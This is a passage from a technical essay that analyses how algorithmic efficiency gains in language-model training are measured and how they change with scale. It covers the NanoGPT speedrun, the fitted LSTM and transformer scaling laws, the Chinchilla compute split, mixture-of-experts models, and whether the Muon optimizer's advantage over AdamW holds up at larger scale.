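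The remainder of 2.25 is probably too low. Gundlach uses a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but the processor reaches this in 16-bit arithmetic only when half the entries in a matrix are zero and it can skip them. Using the ordinary peak, which is half as high, reduces the hardware gain to about 5.5, close to Byrnes's 6, and raises the remainder to 4.5. Gundlach cautions that the prices and the estimate of GPT-2's training text could be wrong by a factor of four.

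Whitfill's 707 and Karpathy's 600 don't confirm each other, because only Karpathy's number includes a roughly sixfold fall in hardware prices. METR takes a 700-fold gain as some reassurance that many more efficiencies remain to be found. That inference is weak if a large part of the gain came from switching to 16-bit arithmetic and better attention code, which a developer can do only once.

### Imported ideas

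Removing the factor of 6.7 that METR attributes to imported ideas leaves a 4.8-fold gain, or about 2.4-fold a year. Counting only ideas invented in the contest leaves a 1.6-fold gain, or about 1.3-fold a year. METR estimates that inventions took about eight times as much work per 1 percent of speed-up as imports, so a combined rate is a poor guide to what researchers can achieve once they have used up the published ideas.

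Excluding every import can also mislead. METR classes both rotary embeddings and FlexAttention as imports. Rotary embeddings, which give a network the positions of words, date from 2021, so a contestant who added them in 2024 was catching up. But FlexAttention was new when a contestant adopted it in November 2024, so it was real progress that year. An estimate of how fast the whole field advances should include imported ideas and date them to their publication, while an estimate of what the contestants discovered should leave them out.

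### Matching the rate to the question

| Question | Measure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| How fast did the record fall from its plain starting point? | Time, May 2024 to March 2026 | 6.5 |
| How fast do contestants improve a program that is already well tuned? | Time, January 2025 to April 2026 | 2.0 |
| How fast have methods reduced the computation for a small GPT-2 since 2019? | FLOP on the same text | 1.6 |
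| How fast has the cost of GPT-2-level training fallen? | Dollars, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 |

The rate of 6.5 is the wrong starting point for estimating frontier progress because it includes so much catching up. The rate of 2.0 is more relevant to recent work on a well-tuned program, but some of the later records exploit the contest's exact target. The rate of 1.6 is the most comparable to frontier estimates that count FLOP over several years. It leaves out gains from better training text, which Gundlach estimates would raise it to about 2.2.

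## How an efficiency gain can change with scale

The speedrun measures gains on a model trained with about 10^18 FLOP. A frontier developer training with 10^26 FLOP might get a larger gain from the same change in method, a smaller one, or none. How much the gain changes depends on the scaling laws of the old and new methods.

### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C / f(C).

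Suppose the old method has a loss of E + a·C^(−α) and the new one E + b·C^(−β). The irreducible loss E is the same for both because it comes from the text. Let C′ be the compute that the new method needs to match the old one. Then

a·C^(−α) = b·C′^(−β)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

f(C) = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is scale-invariant, equal to (a/b)^(1/β) at every compute budget. For example, with an exponent of 0.093, a method that lowers the reducible loss (the part above E) by 6 percent at every budget gives a gain of about 2 at both 10^18 and 10^26 FLOP. If the new law is steeper, so that β exceeds α, the gain grows with compute. If the new law is flatter, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, where the old method is better.

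One way to estimate frontier progress is to assume equal exponents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes an equivalent assumption for capability scores, that new methods raise a model's score by the same amount at every compute budget. It leaves the possibility that this amount varies with compute to future work.

The largest known departure from this assumption is the move from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a compressed memory forward. A transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues fitted these laws:

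LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

Putting these numbers into the formula gives f(C) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.2796. The gain is about 26 at 10^18 FLOP and about 4,450 at 10^26 FLOP. The two curves cross near 10^13 FLOP. If the laws hold at such small budgets, the transformer would have done worse than the LSTM in a contest with a budget below 10^13 FLOP.

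These figures take C to be the LSTM's budget. A developer planning a run usually wants to know how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new model, so C should be the new model's budget. Solving the same equation for the LSTM's budget then gives a gain of (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1), which is much larger at high budgets.

| C | Gain if C is the LSTM's budget | Gain if C is the transformer's budget |
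|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 26 | 91 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 365 | 3,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,450 | 116,000 |

Both columns describe the same pair of curves. Gundlach and colleagues define C as the old method's budget, but their published totals for 2023 agree with their fits only if C is the new model's budget. If the gain is scale-invariant, both definitions give the same result.

### From the LSTM to the modern transformer

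To obtain these laws, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a public collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, since a poor learning rate can make a good architecture perform badly. They also trained a "retro" transformer without four later improvements to the activation function, normalisation, encoding of word positions and learning-rate schedule.

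The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Most of the increase therefore came from switching from the LSTM to the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

The researchers also ablated individual components in a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They found a gain of 1.87 from normalising the data before each layer's calculation instead of after, 1.44 from using rotary embeddings instead of the original way of encoding positions, and 1.17 from SwiGLU, a newer activation function. Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5 percent. Together, the ablated components accounted for a gain of less than 10.

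For innovations that they could not easily test, they used estimates from other papers of about 2 for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, 3 for better text and 1.6 for better tokenizers. An MoE model contains many alternative subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token, while a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Multiplying these factors by 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76 for very small models.

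The reconstruction is very different at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a large budget for 2023. Switching from the LSTM to a transformer contributes a factor of 352, dividing compute better between parameters and text contributes 3.7, and the four later improvements contribute 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Spread over 11 years, this is a factor of 2.1 a year. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000 for the whole field.

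The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360 and, at a loss of 5.3, a gap of 6.28 instead of 7.9. Some later commentary uses those older figures. Because the total halved between versions, it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The factor of 3.7 comes from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size with the more even split of compute between parameters and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. This change needs no new architecture or optimizer.

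Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula is correct and calculate how much compute the older advice wastes. The table gives results from their equations at three compute budgets.

| Training compute | Kaplan split | Chinchilla split | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 50 million parameters, 3.3 billion tokens | 81 million parameters, 2.1 billion tokens | 1.07 |
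| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 34 trillion parameters, 480 billion tokens | 330 billion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 130 |

At the size of the speedrun, the two recommendations are nearly the same, so a contestant who switched would gain about 7 percent. The gain almost disappears near 10^19 FLOP and grows without limit above that. The figure of 130 is hypothetical, because no developer would train a 34-trillion-parameter model on so little text. At large budgets, the formula also gives more tokens per parameter than the rule of thumb of 20, so the exact splits between parameters and text are uncertain.

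*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of Kaplan and colleagues' error to the small scale of their analysis and to leaving embedding parameters out of the count. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. They take up 39 million of the smallest GPT-2's 124 million parameters but only a tiny share of a 70-billion-parameter model, so leaving them out distorts the trend most among small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older law and identified three causes of the error: how the last layer's computation was counted, the length of the warm-up period, and optimizer settings that should have changed with model size. Correcting these brought the results close to Hoffmann and colleagues'. Small runs therefore misled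 Kaplan and colleagues partly because of how they counted parameters and computation and tuned the training, not because small models are inherently uninformative.

### Why separate gains do not simply multiply

Researchers often multiply the gains of individual techniques to estimate their combined effect. This overstated the total in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The separate gains of the four components missing from the retro transformer multiply to 3.55×, but restoring all four together gave a gain of 1.33×. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

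The likely reason is that the components of a modern model suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting one component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in the Model T. An ablation that reverts one component measures the efficiency lost from both the older part and the mismatch, so multiplying the results of several ablations counts the mismatch several times.

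The size of the shortfall depends on the method of measurement. The fitted scaling laws give 1.33 for the four components, while a direct comparison of training curves gives 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

The speedrun's total of 31 does not have this problem, because each contestant starts from the previous record and measures the gain with all the earlier changes in place. The difficulty appears when someone estimates how much individual tricks from the record would help a frontier developer. A technique that saved 10 percent on top of one set of methods may save less on top of another, particularly if the developer already solves the same problem in a different way.

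### How the reference algorithm affects measured progress

Suppose a developer discovers nothing new for several years and trains the same kind of MoE transformer with 3.5 times more compute each year. If the MoE gain over a dense transformer is fixed at 2, the developer's methods stay twice as efficient as that baseline and show no progress. But an LSTM's loss falls more slowly with compute, so the gain over an LSTM grows with compute C as C^0.39, which is a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63, each year. Gundlach and colleagues likewise report apparent growth of 63 percent a year against the LSTM and none against the dense transformer.

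An analyst who compares increasingly large models with an old baseline can therefore mistake the growing benefit of one past discovery for a series of new discoveries. The speedrun avoids this mistake because its target loss is fixed, so the reference program always needs the same amount of compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much the artefact matters, using figures from the first version of the study. If compute follows the growing budgets of frontier training, efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute is held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rises only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives a factor of 1.58 a year and a doubling time of about 18 months. Most of the gain at fixed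 compute comes from one change, from LSTM to transformer, so neither the 13-month nor the 18-month doubling time is a good forecast for a period without a comparable discovery.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger, and 10^26 FLOP is 500 million times larger. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the exponents into a very large error in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in each direction while keeping the predicted losses correct at 10^16 FLOP. The total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860.

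The fits are close, so the main uncertainty is tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper scaling law, although the two-layer version they tried did worse than the one-layer version. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, which probably favours the LSTM, because a transformer's ability to look back directly at earlier tokens should be more valuable in longer texts.

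Theorists also dispute whether new methods change exponents at all. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models. In their account, one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, another to the network's width and a third to its depth. With the best allocation of training compute, C, the reducible loss then falls as C^(−1/6). They argue that changes to data or architecture affect the coefficients but not the exponents, and they find that their formula fits published losses from three families of models.

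If Liu and Gore are right, improvements to current transformers are scale-invariant once models are large enough, and a difference in slope among tiny models may disappear as the models grow. Gundlach and colleagues' transformer exponent of 0.093 is well below one sixth (0.167), while Hoffmann and colleagues' larger models gave 0.154. This gap would be expected if the tiny models had not yet reached the regime Liu and Gore describe, but it could also come from the different text and tokenizers the two studies used. Part of the theory depends on transformer layers, which the LSTM lacks, so the LSTM's flatter slope does not directly contradict the theory.

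Newer experiments on larger models support a middle position. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested a method that starts with a shallow transformer and adds layers partway through training. They fitted separate recipes for model size, training text and other settings to each architecture, so that poor tuning would not look like a change of exponent. The efficiency gain over a standard transformer was 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, and its loss matched the prediction. The gain was 1.8 at this scale, 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and is projected to be 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

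A hundred-thousand-fold increase in compute therefore raises this gain by a factor of 1.7, compared with a factor of 25 under the LSTM and transformer laws. Architectural changes within the transformer family can apparently alter the exponent, but this one alters it only slightly. This result may also fit Liu and Gore's theory, which derives the effect of depth from layers doing similar work and under which a different design might not be bound by the current exponents.

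### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues' fixed gain of 2 for MoE models is probably too low for large training budgets. They based it on comparisons that held the number of experts (the model's alternative subnetworks) constant. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) that the efficiency gap between MoE and dense models widens as model size and training budget grow.

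Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found the same pattern. The gain grew as a power of compute, and it was larger for models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. Their formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts for each token. To check it, they trained an MoE model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. Trained on the same trillion tokens, it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters while using about a seventh of the compute.

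That test somewhat favors the MoE model because the dense model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, far from its most efficient ratio. Forethought cites a gain of 20 at only 10^20 FLOP from Krajewski and colleagues' paper, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP. The direction of the trend is therefore much better established than its size.

This case also shows a bias in how past progress is reconstructed. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach acknowledges that the study selected changes already known to have been important. Developers kept those changes because they worked as budgets grew, so the sample contains few whose value declined. Some gains do shrink with scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites experiments in which newer optimizers' advantage fell from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1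 times at 1.2 billion, and Forethought points to evidence that filtering the training text helps at small budgets but not at sufficiently large ones.

### Does a large gain need large experiments?

A gain that grows with compute may still be visible in a small experiment. The categories in *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025) blur this point. The paper calls an advance compute-independent if it gives similar benefits at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it gives little benefit, or does harm, at low compute but helps greatly at high compute. From published results, it classes the transformer, MoE models and two ways of simplifying attention as compute-dependent, with gains of up to 50-fold for the transformer. It classes rotary embeddings, layer normalisation and FlashAttention as compute-independent, with gains of no more than about 1.7-fold in FLOP.

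In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by one of the researchers, Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99 percent of historical gains to compute-dependent advances and concludes that developing and validating them required large amounts of compute. If so, a contest like the speedrun would miss nearly all the important advances.

The paper's experiments give this conclusion little support. Foley and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models for 50,000 steps, changing one technique at a time. A revised version, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reports the results at two model sizes.

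| Technique | Predicted group | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent techniques together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

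The supposedly dependent techniques improved with size but never became better than the baseline. The supposedly independent ones should by definition have kept about the same gains, but their gains shrank considerably when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes so close together can't establish a trend for either group. The paper also reports a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model, but its own method of calculation should give a gain above 1, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542).

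Critics replied that the experiments do not test whether important advances depend on compute. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a trained model needs to generate text, so its effect on training loss is a poor measure of its value. Foley and colleagues trained no MoE models and used the transformer in every model, so they did not test the two advances with the largest estimated gains.

The transformer's history is also evidence against Josephson's conclusion. By Foley and colleagues' own estimates, the original transformers used between 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and already needed 10 to 50 times less compute than rival translation models. Karpathy's small GPT-2 reproduction used a similar amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold advantage at about 10^15 FLOP. Although the transformer's gain depends strongly on scale, a researcher with one modern processor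 could have detected it in hours.

Josephson's definitions allow for this, since they count an advance as compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and then "continue or accelerate". By that standard, the transformer is compute-independent. If a gain is visible at small scale and grows with compute, contestants can discover the technique, but their results will understate its value at larger scales. If the gain is invisible or negative at small scale, as it nearly is for the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla change, contestants will probably reject the technique.

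### Gains that work at only one size

Scale-invariant and scale-dependent gains both follow smooth trends, but many speedrun improvements may not. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses Zachary Brown's term "scale-specific" for tricks that work only near one model size, such as a particular learning-rate adjustment. The formula for f(C) does not describe these tricks, because it assumes each method follows one power law. A setting tuned to the speedrun's model lowers the loss below the trend at that size, but leaves it unchanged or raises it at other sizes.

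A contest with a fixed target and a nearly fixed model size rewards these tricks, which were unlikely to appear in Gundlach and colleagues' sample of historically important methods. Gundlach sees no speedrun technique that clearly belongs with the strongly scale-dependent changes, so the more likely error in interpreting the contest's results is to count a scale-specific gain as scale-invariant.

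A single measurement cannot separate the kinds. In this invented example, four techniques each show a gain of 1.5 at the speedrun's budget.

| Kind of gain | 10^18 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Scale-dependent, growing as C^0.05 | 1.5 | 1.68 | 3.8 |
| Scale-dependent, shrinking as C^(−0.02) | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.04 |
| Scale-specific | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

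One more test with ten times more compute would identify the scale-specific trick but would not reliably distinguish the other three from each other. With a loss exponent of 0.093, the difference between a gain of 1.5 and one of 1.43 is less than half a percent of the reducible loss, and a slightly better learning rate could produce the same difference.

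## Testing whether a small-scale improvement survives at larger scale

One extra test is rarely enough to show how a gain changes with scale, so a developer considering a new method for a large run first compares it with the old one at a series of increasing sizes, called a scaling ladder. Researchers have run many such comparisons for Muon, the optimizer that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. They disagree about how much of its gain remains in larger models, and much of the disagreement comes from how they tuned Muon and the optimizer they compared it with.

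### Climbing the ladder

The developer starts with several small models and trains each with both methods. At each size it searches for the best hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as learning rate and batch size. It then fits a curve to each method's best losses, predicts the losses of a larger model, and trains that model with both methods. If the new losses match the predictions and the gain is still worthwhile, the developer adds those losses to the fit and repeats the process at the next size. A missed prediction may mean poor tuning, a gain that changes with scale, or a problem that appears only in large models.

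Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give a way to turn losses into a speed-up. For each model size, they fit the loss of AdamW, the standard version of Adam, to the number of training tokens D:

L(D) = a·D^(−b) + c

They then solve for the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss, and divide that number by the tokens the new optimizer used. Suppose b is 0.3 and both optimizers train on the same text, with AdamW's loss ending 0.60 above the floor c and the new optimizer's ending 0.55 above it. AdamW would need (0.60/0.55)^(1/0.3), or about 1.34, times as many tokens.

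Tuning hyperparameters is practical only on the lower rungs. If each rung uses ten times the compute of the one below, a search over 50 settings takes 5 percent of the final run's compute when done three rungs below it, but five times the final run's compute when done one rung below. The speedrun's 10^18 FLOP is eight such rungs below a run of 10^26. The developer therefore needs a rule for setting the hyperparameters of models that are too large to tune.

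### False gains from an untuned baseline

A new method can appear better than an old one because its inventors tuned only the new one. Wen and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model with GPT-3's published settings, which several optimizer papers had used as their baseline. Tuning only the learning rate made the baseline optimizer, AdamW, up to twice as fast. Many of those papers had claimed a twofold speed-up for their own optimizers.

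Small differences in loss matter because they correspond to large differences in compute. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, a 2 percent change in loss is worth about 40 percent in compute (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*). In one of Wen and colleagues' searches, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By the same rule, those two changes were worth more than 20 percent in compute.

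Comparing optimizers at the same settings can be unfair because each may need different ones. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer that uses less memory. Muon has since been used as an under-tuned baseline too. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a method that varies Muon's weight decay and found that, at small scale, about 90 percent of the reported gain disappeared once constant decay was tuned equally carefully. The remaining gain was real, and it grew from about 10 to 21 percent of the original gap as the number of active parameters rose eightfold.

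A contest offers some protection, because a new entry must beat one that rivals tuned to win. varunneal, who wrote about the contest's Muon improvements, quotes Jordan as saying of new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns." But contestants tune at a single model size, so this protection doesn't extend to larger models.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for changing hyperparameters as a network gets wider. The rules are meant to make each training step change every layer's output by about the same amount at any width, so that a learning rate tuned on a small model also works for a large one.

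Each output of a layer is a sum over its d inputs. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the output moves by about η × d. To keep that movement constant as the width grows, η must fall in proportion to 1/d. A developer who found a best learning rate of 0.008 at a width of 512 would use 0.001 at a width of 4,096.

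Muon needs a different learning rate rule from Adam's. It gives every direction of an update a strength of about 1, so a bigger matrix doesn't increase the effect of any direction. Qiu and colleagues derive a learning rate proportional to √(outputs/inputs), which stays constant when both dimensions grow in proportion. Applying Adam's rule to Muon would make the steps of a large model far too small.

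In tests on networks of width 128 to 4,096, adjusting learning rates with μP worked better across sizes than leaving them unchanged, but the best rate still drifted for some optimizers. The theory assumes that width grows while the number of training steps stays fixed, but developers also train larger models for longer. Qiu and colleagues advise more careful study when the width changes more than tenfold.

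Wen and colleagues searched exhaustively for the best settings on models of 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, then fitted a formula for each setting that needed to change with model size and amount of text. To check the formulas, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best loss that search found.

### Muon from the speedrun to Kimi K2

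The speedrun's record 3 was the first to use Muon. AdamW rescales each number in an update separately, whereas Muon works on the whole update matrix and evens out its strength across directions.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI adapted the optimizer for larger models. One problem was the size of the updates. Muon's output O, for a matrix with m rows and n columns, has min(m, n) directions of strength 1, so its typical entry is √(min(m, n)/(mn)), or 1/√max(m, n). In a square matrix that is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.016 at 4,096. Moonshot multiplied the update by a factor that cancels this shrinkage and matches AdamW's typical update size. With weight decay λ included, the new weights are

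W_new = (1 − ηλ)·W − η · 0.2 · √max(m, n) · O

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) uses the same factor for large MoE models, so that a learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW can also be used for Muon. Qiu and colleagues consider this matching incorrect as a scaling rule. If η stays fixed, the factor makes Muon's steps grow with the square root of the width, while μP keeps them constant in a square matrix.

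Qiu and colleagues report that Moonshot's scaling study found Muon to be consistently twice as efficient as AdamW on models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The company then used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model and later Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

That last step exposed a new problem with attention logits, the scores that determine how much one token draws on another. The network computes each score by multiplying a query vector from the first token by a key vector from the second. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that these scores exploded during larger runs, more often with Muon than with AdamW. Capping the scores wasn't enough, because the underlying products could still grow excessively before the cap took effect. Another remedy, QK-Norm, normalizes the lengths of the queries and keys, but it couldn't be used because Kimi K2's form of attention never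 constructs the full keys when generating text.

Moonshot solved this by shrinking the weights that produce the queries and keys after Muon's updates. The company's post *Kimi K2* gives a rule that multiplies the queries by η^α and the keys by η^(1−α), where η is a shrinking factor rather than the learning rate. Their product, the attention score, is therefore multiplied by η. If η is 0.25 and α is 0.5, the queries and keys each halve and the score falls to a quarter of its original value.

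The speedrun was unlikely to reveal this weakness. According to METR, its contestants adopted QK-Norm early, which would have kept the attention scores from growing too large. The optimizer transferred to the larger model, but it had relied on QK-Norm, which did not fit that model.

Since then, GLM-4.5 has been trained with Muon, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* lists Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 among later models trained with it. This adoption is good evidence that Muon works in very large runs, but measuring its compute-equivalent gain would require training a comparable model with AdamW.

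### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. No optimizer beat their tuned AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4. Muon's advantage fell to a factor of about 1.1 in the largest models, and it no longer improved scores on other tests. After 193 billion tokens, the Muon model averaged 66.98 on ten benchmarks and the AdamW model averaged 67.15. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

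According to Qiu and colleagues, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found declining gains, in models of 124 to 720 million parameters. In that study, two refinements of Adam, Mars and AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference from their own results to batch size, since Muon does better with large batches. They used batches of at least 0.4 million tokens, while the other study did its most thorough tuning with batches of 0.1 million or fewer.

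Qiu and colleagues dispute that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks with scale. With learning rates set by μP and weight decay set inversely proportional to width, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay in the way that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient at 1.4 billion parameters, close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

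The weight-decay rule is needed because standard code multiplies the decay by the learning rate. AdamW's learning rate falls as a model widens, so the decay at each step weakens with it. Muon's learning rate hardly changes under μP, so its decay becomes too strong unless the developer reduces it separately. Wen and colleagues identified the learning rate as the only Muon setting that needed retuning with scale, and their full search at 1.2 billion parameters covered only AdamW. Their comparison may therefore have understated Muon's performance in the largest models.

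Several of the same researchers have since moved towards this explanation. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) say in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that the gains shrink under standard constant weight decay. Their replacement, Hyperball, fixes the size of each weight matrix and of each update, so that training changes only the matrix's direction. On models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball gave a 20 to 30 percent speed-up, measured in training tokens, over versions with weight decay. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, attribute the difference mainly to how the effective step size changes during training, not to better update directions. A good learning-rate schedule might therefore capture part of the gain.

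*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also supports a steady advantage. It fitted scaling laws for both optimizers and found almost identical exponents of about 0.05, so the gain was scale-invariant over the range tested. At a loss of 2.635, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute, with a confidence interval from 1.49 to 1.63.

| Study | Largest model compared | Muon's gain over AdamW |
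|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's scaling study | 1.5 billion | About 2 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2 billion | Falls from 1.4 to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Steady at about 1.4 |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | Under 1 billion active | 1.55 at one loss |

The best evidence at larger scale comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained two MoE models with about 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, nearly 7,000 times the compute of Karpathy's small GPT-2 reproduction. The larger model had 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active per token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even though its batches were twice as large, which normally makes each token less useful. The Muon model averaged 63.5 on coding tests, compared with 59.0 for AdamW, but it scored lower on mathematics, with 80.8 compared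 with 84.0.

This result weakens the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, but doesn't directly refute it. The NVIDIA model was an MoE trained on about 125 tokens per active parameter, and both the extra text and the large batches may have favoured Muon. Khona and colleagues also increased the batch size gradually in the large-batch runs but not in the AdamW baseline, so the optimizer was not the only difference. They do not convert the lower loss into a compute multiplier.

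The tuned comparisons make a gain of 1.1 to 1.5 more plausible than Moonshot's factor of 2, and the decline found in 2025 seems to be at least partly a tuning problem. Nobody has published a matched comparison near 10^26 FLOP. At that scale, Muon could have an extra benefit that the speedrun can't measure. Khona and colleagues found that Muon tolerated batches of up to 100 million tokens while AdamW got worse, and large batches let a developer divide the work among more processors. The early 2025 speedrun used batches of only about half a million tokens.

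### Training time and fine-tuning

Most of these studies count tokens or FLOP and leave out the time Muon spends on its own calculations. That time is small in theory. For a square matrix of width n, five rounds of Muon's formula take about 30n³ operations, while learning from a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B. The overhead is therefore

30n³ / 6n²B = 5n/B

In the speedrun, with a width of 768 and half a million tokens per batch, that is about 0.7 percent. For Llama 3 405B, with a width of 16,384 and 16 million tokens per batch, it is about 0.5 percent. The proportion stays small as long as the batch grows with the width.

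Real systems do worse because a large model's matrices are spread over many processors. *Dion* (2025) estimates that Muon would take around 24 seconds per step to process one group of matrices in Llama 3 405B, because existing code made processors repeat one another's calculations. Khona and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each processor whole layers to update and sending the results while other calculations continue.

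Which optimizer wins can depend on how efficient the code is. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when they were compared by training time. The study ran small models on one processor with unoptimised reference code, and Muon's calculations took up more than half the time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the same pattern in much larger image-generating models, at four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower loss at every size, but AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner.

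A lower pretraining loss may also fail to produce a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had been pretrained with the Muon and AdamW optimizers. With enough pretraining text, the AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning, and larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. The researchers' explanation is based on how far the correct token's score exceeds the wrong tokens' scores, relative to the spread among the wrong ones. When this ratio is larger, fine-tuning can disturb the scores more without changing the answer. Muon had the larger ratio after short pretraining and AdamW after long pretraining. If the trend continues, a frontier developer that trains on a great deal of text could lose some of the gain that Muon shows in pretraining.

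### Transfer within the contests

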